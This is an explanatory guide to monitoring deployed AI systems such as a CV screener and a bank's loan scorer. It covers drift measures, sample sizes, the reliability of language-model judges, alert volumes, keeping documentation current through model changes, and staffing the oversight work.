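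Few organisations seem to monitor deployed AI systems systematically. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after release. They propose treating each check as a statistical test with a known rate of false alarms. Their framework covers only predictive models, so it suits loan scoring better than chatbots.

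### Measuring drift in the inputs

Measurements of inputs are the easiest to automate because they don't need ground truth. Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI), which compares how cases are spread over a set of bins now with how they were spread at the baseline:

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e)

Here e is the expected share of cases in a bin, a is the actual share, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum runs over all the bins.

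Suppose the company sorts applicants into four bins by years of work experience, each holding a quarter of the baseline applicants. Then the bank opens a graduate scheme, and less experienced people start to apply.

| Work experience | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | (a − e) · ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.071 |
| Less than average | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.009 |
| More than average | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.011 |
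| Most | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.137 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.228 |

The PSI is about 0.23. No term can be negative, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. The most experienced group contributes the largest term. Its share fell by 15 percentage points, as much as the least experienced group's rose, but the logarithm gives more weight to a fall from 0.25 to 0.10 than to a rise from 0.25 to 0.40.

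A PSI of 0.23 means the company's applicants have changed slightly under the customary cut-offs but significantly under a stricter rule. The customary cut-offs treat a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and 0.25 or more as a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) traces them to a 1994 book on credit scoring. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical data, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2.

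These cut-offs also do not depend on the number of cases. Even if nothing has changed, a PSI calculated from 50 CVs in four bins will exceed 0.1 by chance about 17 per cent of the time. With 2,000 CVs this practically never happens. Using more bins increases the PSI that arises by chance, and the PSI becomes infinite if a bin that was empty at the baseline now holds even one case.

A standard significance test takes account of the number of cases, but in large organisations it can flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank with 100,000 customers in each sample, where the share of men rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent. A common test gives a p-value of 0.15 per cent, which is very strong evidence of change, although hardly anybody at the bank would care about the difference.

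They suggest a simpler measure, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. For the company's applicants this is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.80, so 80 per cent of the old and new distributions coincide. The overlap has no universal cut-off either, but a manager can understand it without training in statistics.

#### Why drift need not mean worse decisions

Like any drift alarm, a high PSI is a reason to investigate and not proof that the screener has got worse.

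Du Pisanie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on 10,000 bank customers. In one simulation, they gave customers fewer recent credit enquiries, which lowers risk, but more credit cards with other banks, which raises it. The PSI for credit cards was about 0.20, yet the average probability of default barely moved, from 9.92 to 9.69 per cent. Risk changed more in another simulation, where six characteristics shifted slightly. The average rose to 10.67 per cent, although the PSI for each of the six stayed below 0.03.

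Both simulations also produced an infinite PSI for a characteristic whose underlying distribution had not changed, because a few customers fell into a previously empty bin.

These simulations track average risk, not the quality of individual decisions. A bank's average risk could stay steady while its model overrates one kind of customer and underrates another. Still, the simulations are a good reason not to retrain a model merely because its PSI crossed a threshold.

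Drift can also do harm in ways the PSI doesn't show. In another of their examples, a new lender enters the market and runs a credit check on everybody for advertising purposes, which adds an enquiry to everyone's file. A model that treats enquiries as a sign of risk will mark people down, although nobody has become less likely to repay. The PSI would rise just as it would if more risky customers had applied, so somebody has to look into the cause.

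### How many cases to check

To find out whether a system's decisions have become worse, an organisation has to compare a sample of them with the correct answers. It needs a larger sample to detect a smaller decline.

Suppose the company's screener and the bank's loan-scoring system were both right in 95 per cent of cases at the baseline, and each organisation wants to notice a fall to 92 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when accuracy hasn't fallen, and wants an 80 per cent chance of an alert when it has. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its statistics handbook, derives a formula for such tests. In terms of error rates, which rise from 0.05 to 0.08, it gives:

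n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) ÷ 0.03]² ≈ 383

The square roots measure how much results vary by chance at each error rate. The factor 1.645 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 0.842 to the 80 per cent chance of detection. The formula divides by the change to be detected, here 0.03, so smaller changes require more cases. To detect a fall of one point, from 95 to 94 per cent, an organisation would have to check about 3,100 cases.

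The rule is to raise an alert if 27 or more of the 383 answers are wrong. A system that is still 95 per cent accurate will average about 19 mistakes per sample and reach 27 in roughly one month out of 20. A system that has fallen to 92 per cent will average about 31 and reach 27 in roughly four months out of five. The chance of missing the fall two months in a row is about 4 per cent.

Both organisations would have to check 383 cases a month, which is 19 per cent of the company's 2,000 but only 0.4 per cent of the bank's 100,000. The sample is the same size because its precision depends on how many cases are in it, and hardly at all on the total. Similarly, the share of heads in 383 tosses of a fair coin varies by the same amount however many times the coin is tossed afterwards. Volume matters slightly if the company wants to know only about this month's 2,000 CVs, because the sample is then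 a fair part of the total. Correcting for this reduces the sample to about 320.

The formula applies when the baseline of 95 per cent is known exactly. If that figure also comes from a sample, the organisation needs about 830 cases for the baseline and another 830 for the current measurement. A larger baseline sample is worth using because the organisation collects it once and uses it every month.

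The calculation also depends on knowing the right answers, which for loans arrive late or never. In the meantime, the bank can ask experienced loan officers to judge a sample, but this only tests whether the model agrees with them, and they could both be wrong.

#### Checking groups separately

An average can hide a serious problem in one group. Suppose one applicant in ten is over 55, and the screener's accuracy falls from 95 to 80 per cent for this group alone. Overall accuracy falls only to 93.5 per cent, so the monthly check on 383 CVs will raise an alert only slightly more than a third of the time.

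To apply the same test to four groups, an organisation needs 383 cases from each, or 1,532 in all. That is 77 per cent of the company's monthly CVs and 1.5 per cent of the bank's loan applications. For a group that makes up 5 per cent of applicants, the company receives only 100 CVs a month, so it would need almost four months to collect enough even if a recruiter read every one. The company can either wait or accept that it will detect only larger declines.

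### Human reviewers and model judges

Checking 383 cases by hand every month takes skilled staff a lot of time. Many firms therefore use a language model to do the checking, a method known as "LLM-as-a-judge". The model receives the output, usually with a list of criteria, and returns a score or a verdict.

The main attraction of using a language model as a judge is its lower cost. For the tests of Hyperscribe, Shah and colleagues estimated that having a clinician write the criteria for one case cost about $29.50, compared with about $0.02 for a language model. Fatigue also doesn't affect a model's judgments.

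Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on studies in which people overseeing an AI system missed its errors, or introduced errors and biases themselves. Reviewers also disagree with one another, so a model judge can be as good as a person without being perfect.

#### How often judges are right

Developers often report how often a judge agrees with people, but this can mislead. If 95 per cent of outputs are correct, a judge that approves everything will agree with a careful reviewer 95 per cent of the time and never find a fault. A better measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

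κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the judge that approves everything gets 0.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers, "85 per cent agreement" with people corresponded to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. If two answers are equally likely to win, 85 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, so the rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the agreement figure leaves out. The best judges did much better on questions with objectively correct answers, with kappas above 0.8. More than half of the judges moved four or more places in the ranking from one set of questions to another, so a judge's published score is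 a poor guide to how it will do on CVs.

A consistent judge can also be biased. Two of the judges gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, yet clearly favoured answers in a particular position. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that one fairly strong judge changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers. Monitoring teams can mostly avoid this bias by having the judge score one output at a time.

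The evidence on whether judges prefer longer answers is harder to reconcile. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in any of their judges. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers and found an effect of roughly 13 per cent for a family of judges, one of which also appears in the other study. However, the first study looked at natural differences in length and the second at deliberate padding. CVs are often padded, so a firm that uses a judge on them should test it on its own material.

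People are not always the better standard. In the study by Yang and colleagues, human agreement on one dataset reached a kappa of 0.92, compared with 0.75 for the best judge. On another dataset, made from technical questions, human agreement was only 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the best judge. When experts disagree that much, the organisation first needs clearer criteria.

#### Judges that share the system's mistakes

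A judge built on a similar model may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a 2025 study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers. If the screener and its judge both undervalue a Portuguese degree, the judge will not flag the error.

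Taking a vote among several judges may not help much. When Yang and colleagues polled the same small model repeatedly, accuracy rose from 46.3 per cent with one vote to 47.5 with three and 48.2 with five. Mixing models from different families also helped less than it would if their errors were independent. However, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families matched human raters more closely than one large judge did. Mixed panels are worth trying, but a firm shouldn't treat the judges' votes as independent.

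After the organisation replaces the judge, a drop in the monitored system's score may mean that the system got worse or that the new judge is stricter. The organisation can find out which by keeping a fixed set of cases with human answers and running both judges on it. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends audit logs, version tracking, drift monitoring and periodic re-validation for judges in use, much the same measures as for any other AI system. It also warns of greater risk when the judge handles protected health information. Similarly, sending CVs to an outside judge gives another company a copy of them.

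#### Correcting for the judge's errors

An organisation can use an imperfect judge if it knows how often the judge is wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building the judge's error rates into the estimate instead of treating its verdicts as correct.

Suppose the judge catches 80 per cent of the screener's wrong scores and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the right ones. If 5 per cent of scores are wrong, the judge flags 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75 per cent of CVs, and more than half of the flags are mistaken. To recover the true error rate, the company subtracts the false-flag rate from the share of CVs flagged, then divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-flag rate: (0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05.

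If the screener's error rate rises to 8 per cent, the share of flagged CVs rises to 11 per cent. The judge's errors reduce a change of 3 points to one of 2.25, and the company needs about 1,050 judged cases instead of 383 to detect it. At a few cents each, these may still be good value. But the company has to measure the judge's 80 and 5 per cent rates on its own CVs with human reviewers, and measure them again when anything changes.

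A natural arrangement is for the judge to screen every case and for people to review those it flags. If 100 of 2,000 CVs had wrong scores, this judge would flag 175 CVs, of which 80 would be real errors. It would miss the other 20 errors, and reviewers who read only flagged cases would never see them, so they should also read a random sample of unflagged cases.

### How many alerts to expect

Every measurement with a threshold will sometimes cross it by chance. Suppose the bank takes 15 measurements a day on each of its 20 systems and repeats them for four groups of people. That makes 20 × 15 × 4 = 1,200 tests a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the bank should expect 12 alerts a day when nothing is wrong. The company, with one system and the same measurements, runs 60 tests a day and should expect about three false alerts every five days.

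If a real fault causes one alert a week, the bank's staff have to find it among 84 false ones. After a month or two, they are unlikely to still be reading each alert carefully.

The bank could make each test stricter. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would reduce the total to 1.2 false alarms a day, but stricter tests miss more real faults unless they use more data. For the accuracy check, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.1 per cent raises the required sample from 383 cases to about 900.

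It could also wait for the same test to fail on two consecutive days. This would leave about one false alert every eight days if the days were independent, but they often aren't, because a measurement over the past week shares six days of data with the previous day's. Waiting the extra day hardly matters for a slow change in CVs, but an agent that is paying the wrong suppliers can do a lot of damage in that time.

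Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false. The bank could, for example, aim to keep false alerts to an average of one in ten or fewer. These methods adjust the strictness of each test to the results of the others, so the bank doesn't have to choose one fixed cut-off for all 1,200.

Some tests don't need to run every day. One participant at the NIST workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", and Rao and colleagues list the right frequency as an open question. It is reasonable to base the frequency on how fast harm can build up and how fast new data arrive. If the bank ran five of its 15 measurements daily and the other ten weekly, it would have about five false alerts a day instead of 12.

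An alert should include the measurement, its baseline and current value, the number of cases behind it, the model version, and a link to some examples, so that its reader can start work on the problem. The organisation also has to make sure the alert reaches someone who has the authority to act on it.

### Watching a shared ability across many uses

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to monitor several uses of a language model together. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose capability-based monitoring for hospitals. A hospital would monitor an ability that many tasks share, such as summarising or translating, instead of monitoring each task separately.

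Kellogg and colleagues argue that developers should expect a traditional medical model to get worse as patients change, because it learned one task from one group of patients. They conclude that the same decline can't be assumed to be inevitable for a general language model, which never learned from a particular hospital's patients, and that problems are more likely to come from prompts, outdated knowledge or the way people use the model. Tasks that rely on the same model may also share its faults.

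In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and prepare discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves something out in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the omissions from all three tasks, it finds that they occur when the input exceeds a certain length, so it shortens the inputs for all three. The paper doesn't report a real hospital that has tried the method and found more faults.

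Pooling the checks can make a problem somewhat easier to detect when it affects every kind of summary. Suppose the bank uses one model to summarise complaints, phone calls and contracts, and checks 128 summaries of each kind a month. If omissions rise from 5 to 8 per cent in all three, each separate check has slightly less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting the increase, while a pooled check of all 384 summaries has an 80 per cent chance. Separate checks give the bank three chances to detect it, however. If the bank sets the three checks to produce no more false alarms in total than the pooled check, at least one of them will detect the increase about 69 per cent of the time.

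If only the contract summaries get worse, the pooled rate of omissions rises from 5 to just 6 per cent, and the pooled check detects the change about one time in four. The separate check on contracts would detect it almost half the time. Pooling therefore makes shared faults easier to detect and local ones harder, and the bank doesn't know in advance which kind will occur.

The better argument for capability-based monitoring is probably that it helps people find causes. Three teams that each see a handful of omissions are unlikely to discover that long inputs cause them, but a single team with all the cases might, and could then fix the problem everywhere at once. The bank would need a common log format and definition of an omission across its uses, and a record of which model each use runs on. It could then calculate both the pooled and the separate figures from the same reviewed cases,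 without extra work for reviewers.

A language model may not decline in the way a sepsis predictor does, but Kellogg and colleagues expect it to behave differently across populations, in ways that are hard to predict. If the bank's customers start complaining in Portuguese, the quality of the summaries may well change. Measuring the inputs is still useful for noticing such a shift.

Kellogg and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of capabilities, that one repair may not suit every task, and that very high-risk uses will still need their own monitoring. At the bank, capability-based monitoring might work for summaries of complaints, calls and contracts. The CV screener and the loan-scoring system should keep their own checks, because a wrong answer from either can stop somebody from getting a job or a loan.

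## Keeping the documentation accurate as the system changes

An alert is only useful if the baseline behind it still describes the system in use. If a company replaces its model but keeps the old baseline, a fall in the average score could be due to a fault or just to the change of model.

### The records and their readers

A deployed system needs about six kinds of record. The AI Act's technical documentation covers much of their content, but people also need each kind for their ordinary work.

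| Record | What it holds for the CV screener | Who reads it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| System description | Purpose, components, intended users, known limits | The bank, to judge whether the screener suits a job; new engineers, to learn how it works |
| Data and test records | Origin of the test CVs, results overall and by group, version tested | Analysts, to compare live results with earlier ones |
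| Monitoring plan | Measurements, sample sizes, baselines, thresholds, who gets the alerts | Whoever runs the checks; a regulator, to see whether they are adequate |
| Change log | Date, version, what changed | An engineer looking for the cause of a fault |
| Incident log | What went wrong, whom it affected, what staff did about it | Support staff, to recognise a fault that returns |
| Decision record | The options, the choice, the reasons, who decided | A successor who is thinking of reversing the choice |

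The decision record is the easiest to neglect because the people who made the decision don't need it. But three sentences on why the screener ignores gaps in employment would stop a new engineer from mistaking this behaviour for a bug and changing it.

### How records go out of date

Edits to the prompt, the written instructions the model receives with each CV, are much easier to miss than a switch to a new model. An engineer can change one sentence in a minute, and the screener may then score career changers differently.

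*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Programmers normally attach a short note to each change they save. Of 931 such notes, only 204 mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts", so only 62 of the 931, or about 7 per cent, gave any specific information. A language model picked out the 204 notes and may have missed some. Firms with paying customers may also be more careful than open-source projects. The software that stores the code keeps the old and new wording, so the missing information is usually the reason for the change.

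Some edits also made the prompt contradict itself. In one project, a developer changed an instruction so that the model would produce code in chunks of 150 lines, but left a later reference to the next 400 lines. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to check whether documented changes had the intended effect, but only seven of 101 projects had tests or example inputs they could use.

Records can go out of date even when the company doesn't change the software. If the bank starts using the screener to choose staff for promotion, the stated purpose is now wrong and the old tests don't cover the new use. A data feed can also change, for example if the bank starts sending job descriptions in a new format, with the required qualifications in a different place.

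Suppliers can also change a component without warning. Participants in NIST's workshops described the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" and of checking new features before anyone uses them. One asked how to keep technical and policy documents up to date with these changes, a question Rao and colleagues do not answer.

### Updating the records with each release

The most reliable approach is to make the records part of the release, so that the company can't publish a new version of the screener without them. It starts with a written list of events that require an update:

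- a new model, or a new version of the same one
- any edit to the prompt
- a new or altered data source
- a new cut-off or alert threshold
- a new use, or a new group of people whom the system affects
- a supplier's notice of a change
- an incident that reveals an unknown limit

The company then gives the whole system, including the model, prompt, code and settings, one version number. It puts this number on every record and in every log entry. If an applicant whom the bank rejected in March complains in June, staff can look up the March version and read its documentation. The number also helps when two customers use different versions, because a single "current" document would be wrong for one of them.

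Software can fill in many of the fields more reliably than a tired engineer can. The build process, which assembles a release from its parts, can copy in the model's name, the full prompt, the list of software components, the date and the test results.

But it can't supply information that nobody has written. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a tool to generate machine-readable inventories for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The inventories scored 54.3 out of 100 on average. Required fields, such as a serial number, were 100 per cent complete, but largely because the tool generates them itself, so a high score on them is weak evidence of the developer's care. Fields such as limitations and ethical considerations were only 19.5 per cent complete, though the tool may have missed some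 information that was there.

People have to write the documentation fields that cover the system's purpose, its known limits, the reasons for decisions and why the measured accuracy is good enough. A named approver checks these fields against the system. The release software blocks each version until the approver has signed and every required field has an entry.

This block has an obvious weakness, which is that software can easily detect an empty field but not a false one. An engineer in a hurry will paste in last month's text. It helps to show the approver only what differs from the previous version, and to reject test results that carry an old version number. The company also needs an exception for emergencies, so that it can withdraw a harmful version at once and complete the record within, say, two working days. (After a serious incident, it must still inform the authorities before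 altering anything they may need as evidence.)

#### Why periodic review is still necessary

Many organisations review their documents on fixed dates. If changes happen at random times and the review comes once a year, a change goes unrecorded for six months on average. By then, the people involved may have forgotten why they made it.

Updating the documentation with each release avoids that delay, but it misses changes that don't involve a release, such as the bank's new use of the screener or a supplier's unannounced update. It also handles gradual change poorly, because twenty prompt edits, each too small to justify a new description, can add up to a different product.

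It makes sense for the company both to update the affected records at each release and to have someone compare all the records with the live system every six months and ask the bank how it uses the screener. Just rereading the documents would miss most errors, because an outdated description can still be clear and consistent.

Two automatic checks can run in between. One compares the model version in the log with the version in the documentation and raises an alert if they differ. The other scores the same 50 CVs every week, in case the supplier changes the model but not its name. Since scores vary by chance, the company should look at the average rather than react to one odd CV.

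### Replacing the language model in the CV screener

Suppose the screener is at version 3.2, and the supplier of its language model announces it will withdraw the model in three months. The company chooses a newer model, adjusts the prompt to suit it and calls the result version 4.0.

An organisation replacing a model should open a decision record before it starts testing, listing the alternatives it considered and the lowest accuracy it will accept. If it set that minimum after seeing the results, it would be tempted to accept whatever the new model achieved. It should also record whether the replacement counts as a significant design change under the AI Act, and why.

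#### Which tests to repeat

The company runs both versions on the same 400 CVs, which experienced recruiters have already judged. Version 3.2 agrees with the recruiters on 380 and version 4.0 on 376. The comparison depends on the 24 CVs where only one version agreed with the recruiters, which was version 3.2 on 14 and version 4.0 on 10. A split like this could easily occur by chance, so the test gives no good evidence of a decline, but accuracy may still have fallen by about three percentage points. If a fall of that size would be unacceptable, the company needs to test more CVs.

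The company also has to repeat the tests for separate groups of applicants, for CVs in Portuguese and for hidden text meant to manipulate the score. It should score some CVs ten times each to see how much the new model's answers vary. If it uses another language model as a judge, it must measure the judge's error rates again. But if the component that opens PDF files hasn't changed, the company doesn't have to test it again. The earlier result can stay in the file, labelled with the version it came from.

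A new version can also change the average score. Suppose it rises from 61 to 66 on the same CVs. The old alert threshold was 57, four points below the old average. If nobody changes the threshold, the new version's average will have to fall nine points before anyone gets an alert.

| Record | What the company changes |
|---|---|
| System description | The model, its supplier and any new limits |
| Data and test records | Adds the results for 4.0 and keeps those for 3.2 |
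| Monitoring plan | Baseline from 61 to 66, threshold from 57 to 62, the judge's new error rates |
| Change log | Adds the release date, the new model and the edited prompt |
| Incident log | Notes which earlier faults reappeared when staff tested for them again |
| Decision record | Adds the final choice, the reasons and the approver's name |

The new baseline is provisional until the company has measured it again on live CVs.

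#### What the bank needs to know

The company should notify the bank well before the switch, giving the date, the test results, any new limits and the revised instructions for use. It should also say whether CVs will now go to a different supplier or country, and how long version 3.2 will remain available. Most importantly, it has to explain that scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Suppose the bank's recruiters start by reading every CV that scores 70 or more. Under the old version, 30 per cent of 1,500 CVs a month scored that high, or 450. Under the new one, 41 per cent do, or 615, so the recruiters have 165 more CVs to read each month although the applicants are no better. Raising the cut-off to about 75 would bring the number back to roughly 450.

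If the bank switches to the new version halfway through a recruitment round, people who apply in the second week score about five points higher on average than those who apply in the first. The bank should wait until the round ends to switch, or rescore everyone with the new version.

The bank then needs to add the new model and the date of the design change to its own inventory entry. Recruiters need new guidance on what a score of 70 means, and the bank needs a new baseline for how often they overrule the screener. If CVs now go to another supplier, the bank also has to update its data-protection records.

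### How complete published documentation is

The company can describe its own prompt and tests, but it depends on the supplier to document the language model inside the screener. Suppliers' documentation varies a great deal.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 items of public information. The researchers contacted 23 companies, seven of which sent reports, and compiled reports on six others themselves. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4 per cent of them. The companies could then reply, and their replies raised the average score by almost ten points, so the results partly reflect how much effort each company put into taking part.

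The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2024 average was 58, but the two averages are not directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new and the set of companies had changed. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also described uneven progress among 13 organisations in documenting the effects of their models.

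The findings on versions matter most for a firm trying to keep its own records accurate. All 13 companies published a change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, disclosed no rules for numbering and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues point out that customers may then struggle to tell what changed or whether they are using the right version.

The index measures what companies publish, so a low score doesn't prove that a company keeps poor records internally. But the screener's developers can't read those records unless their contract gives them access.

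Smaller developers mostly publish a model card, a short structured document on a model's purpose, tests and limits. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) started with the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face. Of 926 cards in English, only 231 had at least 1,000 words of description. The study closely examined 48 of these, so its sample was better than average. Even so, 18 of the 48 gave no date for the model, which makes it hard to tell whether the card is current. Nineteen listed no uses to avoid, and 44 had no results for groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as older women.

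Documentation tends to cover technical details more completely than risks. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90 per cent covered the model's architecture and evaluation measures, while over 80 per cent had nothing on how to interpret its outputs. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) found weak coverage of governance matters such as incident reporting. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), even documents meant to describe whole systems mostly leave out components other than the model, such as access controls and logging.

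*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that models' popularity explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how thorough their cards were. The paper also warns that firms building on a model often can't tell which of its behaviours come from an earlier model. If the screener marks down applicants for career breaks, the company may not be able to find out whether the problem began in its supplier's model or in an older model that the supplier built on.

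These studies mostly record which topics the documents cover. Checking whether an entry is still true takes much more work, so completeness figures probably make documentation look better than it is.

### Documentation drafted by AI

Writing all this takes time, but language models can produce a first draft quickly. Toma and colleagues had one write cards for their 48 models from the developers' published files and papers. They judged 26 of the cards entirely correct. The other 22 had between one and three wrong sections each. In total, about 2 per cent of sections were wrong.

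About 60 per cent of the errors were statements that didn't match the source the card cited, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23 per cent were invented, usually as plausible guesses to fill a gap. The remaining 17 per cent involved citations the checkers couldn't confirm, in some cases only because the researchers had removed or shortened a file.

The true error rate could be higher, because language models did the checking and nobody verified their verdicts by hand. The checkers also had only the files that each card cited, so a card that accurately copied an outdated file could pass. In one case, the draft used a technical figure of 80 from a research paper, while the documented model's configuration file gave 128. The paper may well have described an earlier version. Someone updating the screener's records could make the same mistake by giving the AI an old test report.

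*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 2,541 entries, reports that omissions are a bigger problem than false statements when AI models draft model cards. The best model left out 21 per cent of the fields that a complete model card should contain, and giving it more source material hardly helped. On average, the models covered more than 70 per cent of basic details but less than half of the fields on ethics and maintenance. The study tested small and mid-sized models from 2025, so stronger current models may omit less. Zhang and colleagues advise treating the output as a draft for experts to check.

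Even rearranging an existing document can introduce errors. When Toma and colleagues asked a model to move the text of the 48 cards into a standard template without adding anything, about 10 per cent of the sections needed corrections for invented or misread content. The company should remember this if it uses AI to move its monitoring plan into the European Commission's forthcoming template.

AI may be more useful for finding what people missed. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent and their own team search for the same company information. On average, for each company, the agent found additional material on 13 indicators, while the team found material on eight that the agent had missed. Experts had to remove irrelevant results from the agent's findings. A company could similarly ask an agent to compare its documentation with its code and list every apparent contradiction for an engineer to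 check.

### Is documentation only paperwork?

Some engineers see documentation as paperwork that has no effect on safety. They have a point, because filling in a form doesn't make a model more accurate and takes hours that could go into testing. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that compliance had become "incredibly burdensome" and described waiting months for approval of field studies.

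There is also little direct evidence that better records lead to better outcomes. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, 2026) developed a method for outsiders to assess both how an organisation builds and runs an AI system and how well the system performs. They tried it on two real systems and found it could identify specific problems. But they did not try to show that a better process causes better results, which they say would take long studies across several fields. They rely on the widely accepted premise that it does.

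Some records are more clearly worth keeping than others. If the recorded baseline is wrong, the new screener's average score could fall by nine points before anybody noticed. Without a change log, an engineer may spend days looking for the edit that caused a fault. In both cases, the fault affects applicants for longer. It is much harder to see how a page of general statements about the company's commitment to fairness would help them.

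For each field, the company should ask who would act differently if the contents were wrong. If nobody would, and no law or contract requires the field, the company should delete it. A short file is easier to keep accurate, and an inaccurate file can be worse than none, because an analyst who finds an old baseline will probably use it instead of measuring a new one.

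## Staffing the work: roles, skills and hours

Somebody has to read the sampled CVs, investigate the alerts and correct the documentation. Some of these jobs may be full-time posts at the bank, but at the company most will take a few hours a month on top of a person's main work.

### The jobs, and which ones to keep apart

| Job | What the person does | What they must know | Who could do it at the company |
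|---|---|---|---|
| System owner | Answers for the system and its records | What the system is for, whom it affects, what has changed | The product manager |
| Monitoring engineer | Keeps the logs, measurements and alerts working | The system's components and how they fit together | A software engineer |
| Data scientist | Chooses samples and thresholds, judges whether a change is real | Statistics, and how models fail | The same engineer, with outside help at the start |
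| Domain reviewer | Judges outputs | The work itself, here recruitment | An experienced recruiter, paid by the hour |
| Legal or compliance officer | Keeps track of duties and deadlines, prepares incident reports | The AI Act, data-protection law, discrimination law | An outside lawyer |
| Security analyst | Looks for attacks and misuse | How people break into software and manipulate models | An outside firm |
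| Manager able to suspend | Decides whether to switch the system off | What a fault does to people, and what stopping costs | The founder |

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of the literature on hospitals, found general support for a similar mix of specialists. The literature also recommends including patient representatives, a role missing from the table. For a CV screener, the equivalent would be a representative of job applicants. The company is unlikely to employ one, but it could ask a few recent applicants to test its complaints process.

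The domain reviewer's job is easy to underrate. *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, a proposal for hospitals, suggests that a clinician or documentation specialist sample finished records and mark each factual statement as supported, unsupported or indeterminate. It also recommends regularly testing reviewers without AI help to check whether they can still judge independently. The company's recruiter likewise needs enough experience to disagree with the screener.

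According to Gaube and colleagues, intervening takes authority, a correct understanding of the situation, coordination with other overseers, and willingness, as well as skill. An analyst whose last false alarm cost the firm a day's sales may wait too long the next time. Gaube and colleagues also warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

One person can do several of these jobs, but some combinations create conflicts of interest that weaken the monitoring. The engineer who wrote the screener's prompt shouldn't be the only judge of its outputs, because an author tends to interpret doubtful results charitably. A sales manager whose bonus depends on the screener shouldn't be the only person able to suspend it. Someone judged on the number of alerts shouldn't set the alert thresholds alone, because raising them is the quickest way to reduce that number.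 The company can't fully avoid such conflicts, because its founder is probably also its chief salesperson. It could at least let the system owner suspend the screener for 24 hours without asking for approval.

Giving one job to two people can weaken each person's sense of responsibility so much that neither acts. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk in a hiring example with two formally designated overseers. It is safer to name one person for each job, with a deputy who takes over at stated times.

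### Estimating the hours

A monthly check of 383 cases per AI system would usually reveal a fall in accuracy from 95 to 92 per cent. At five minutes a case, this would take about 32 hours a month for the company's one system and about 640 for the bank's twenty. If each false alert takes 20 minutes to investigate, the bank's 12 or so a day would add about four hours of work daily. The company has about three false alerts every five days, which would add 12 minutes a day on average.

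Someone may also have to be on duty at night. A week has 168 hours, and an employee works perhaps 34 on average after holidays and sickness, so staffing one position around the clock takes about five people.

| Work | Company, hours a month | Bank, hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing cases | 32 | 638 |
| Investigating false alerts | 6 | 120 |
| One seat staffed around the clock | 728 | 728 |

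An employee on these terms works about 147 hours a month, so reviews and false alerts would need about a quarter of a person at the company and about five people at the bank. Staffing one seat around the clock would take about five people at either organisation. That is an eighth of the company's staff, but a very small share of the bank's 20,000. At the company, the seat would also take 19 times as many hours as reviews and false alerts together.

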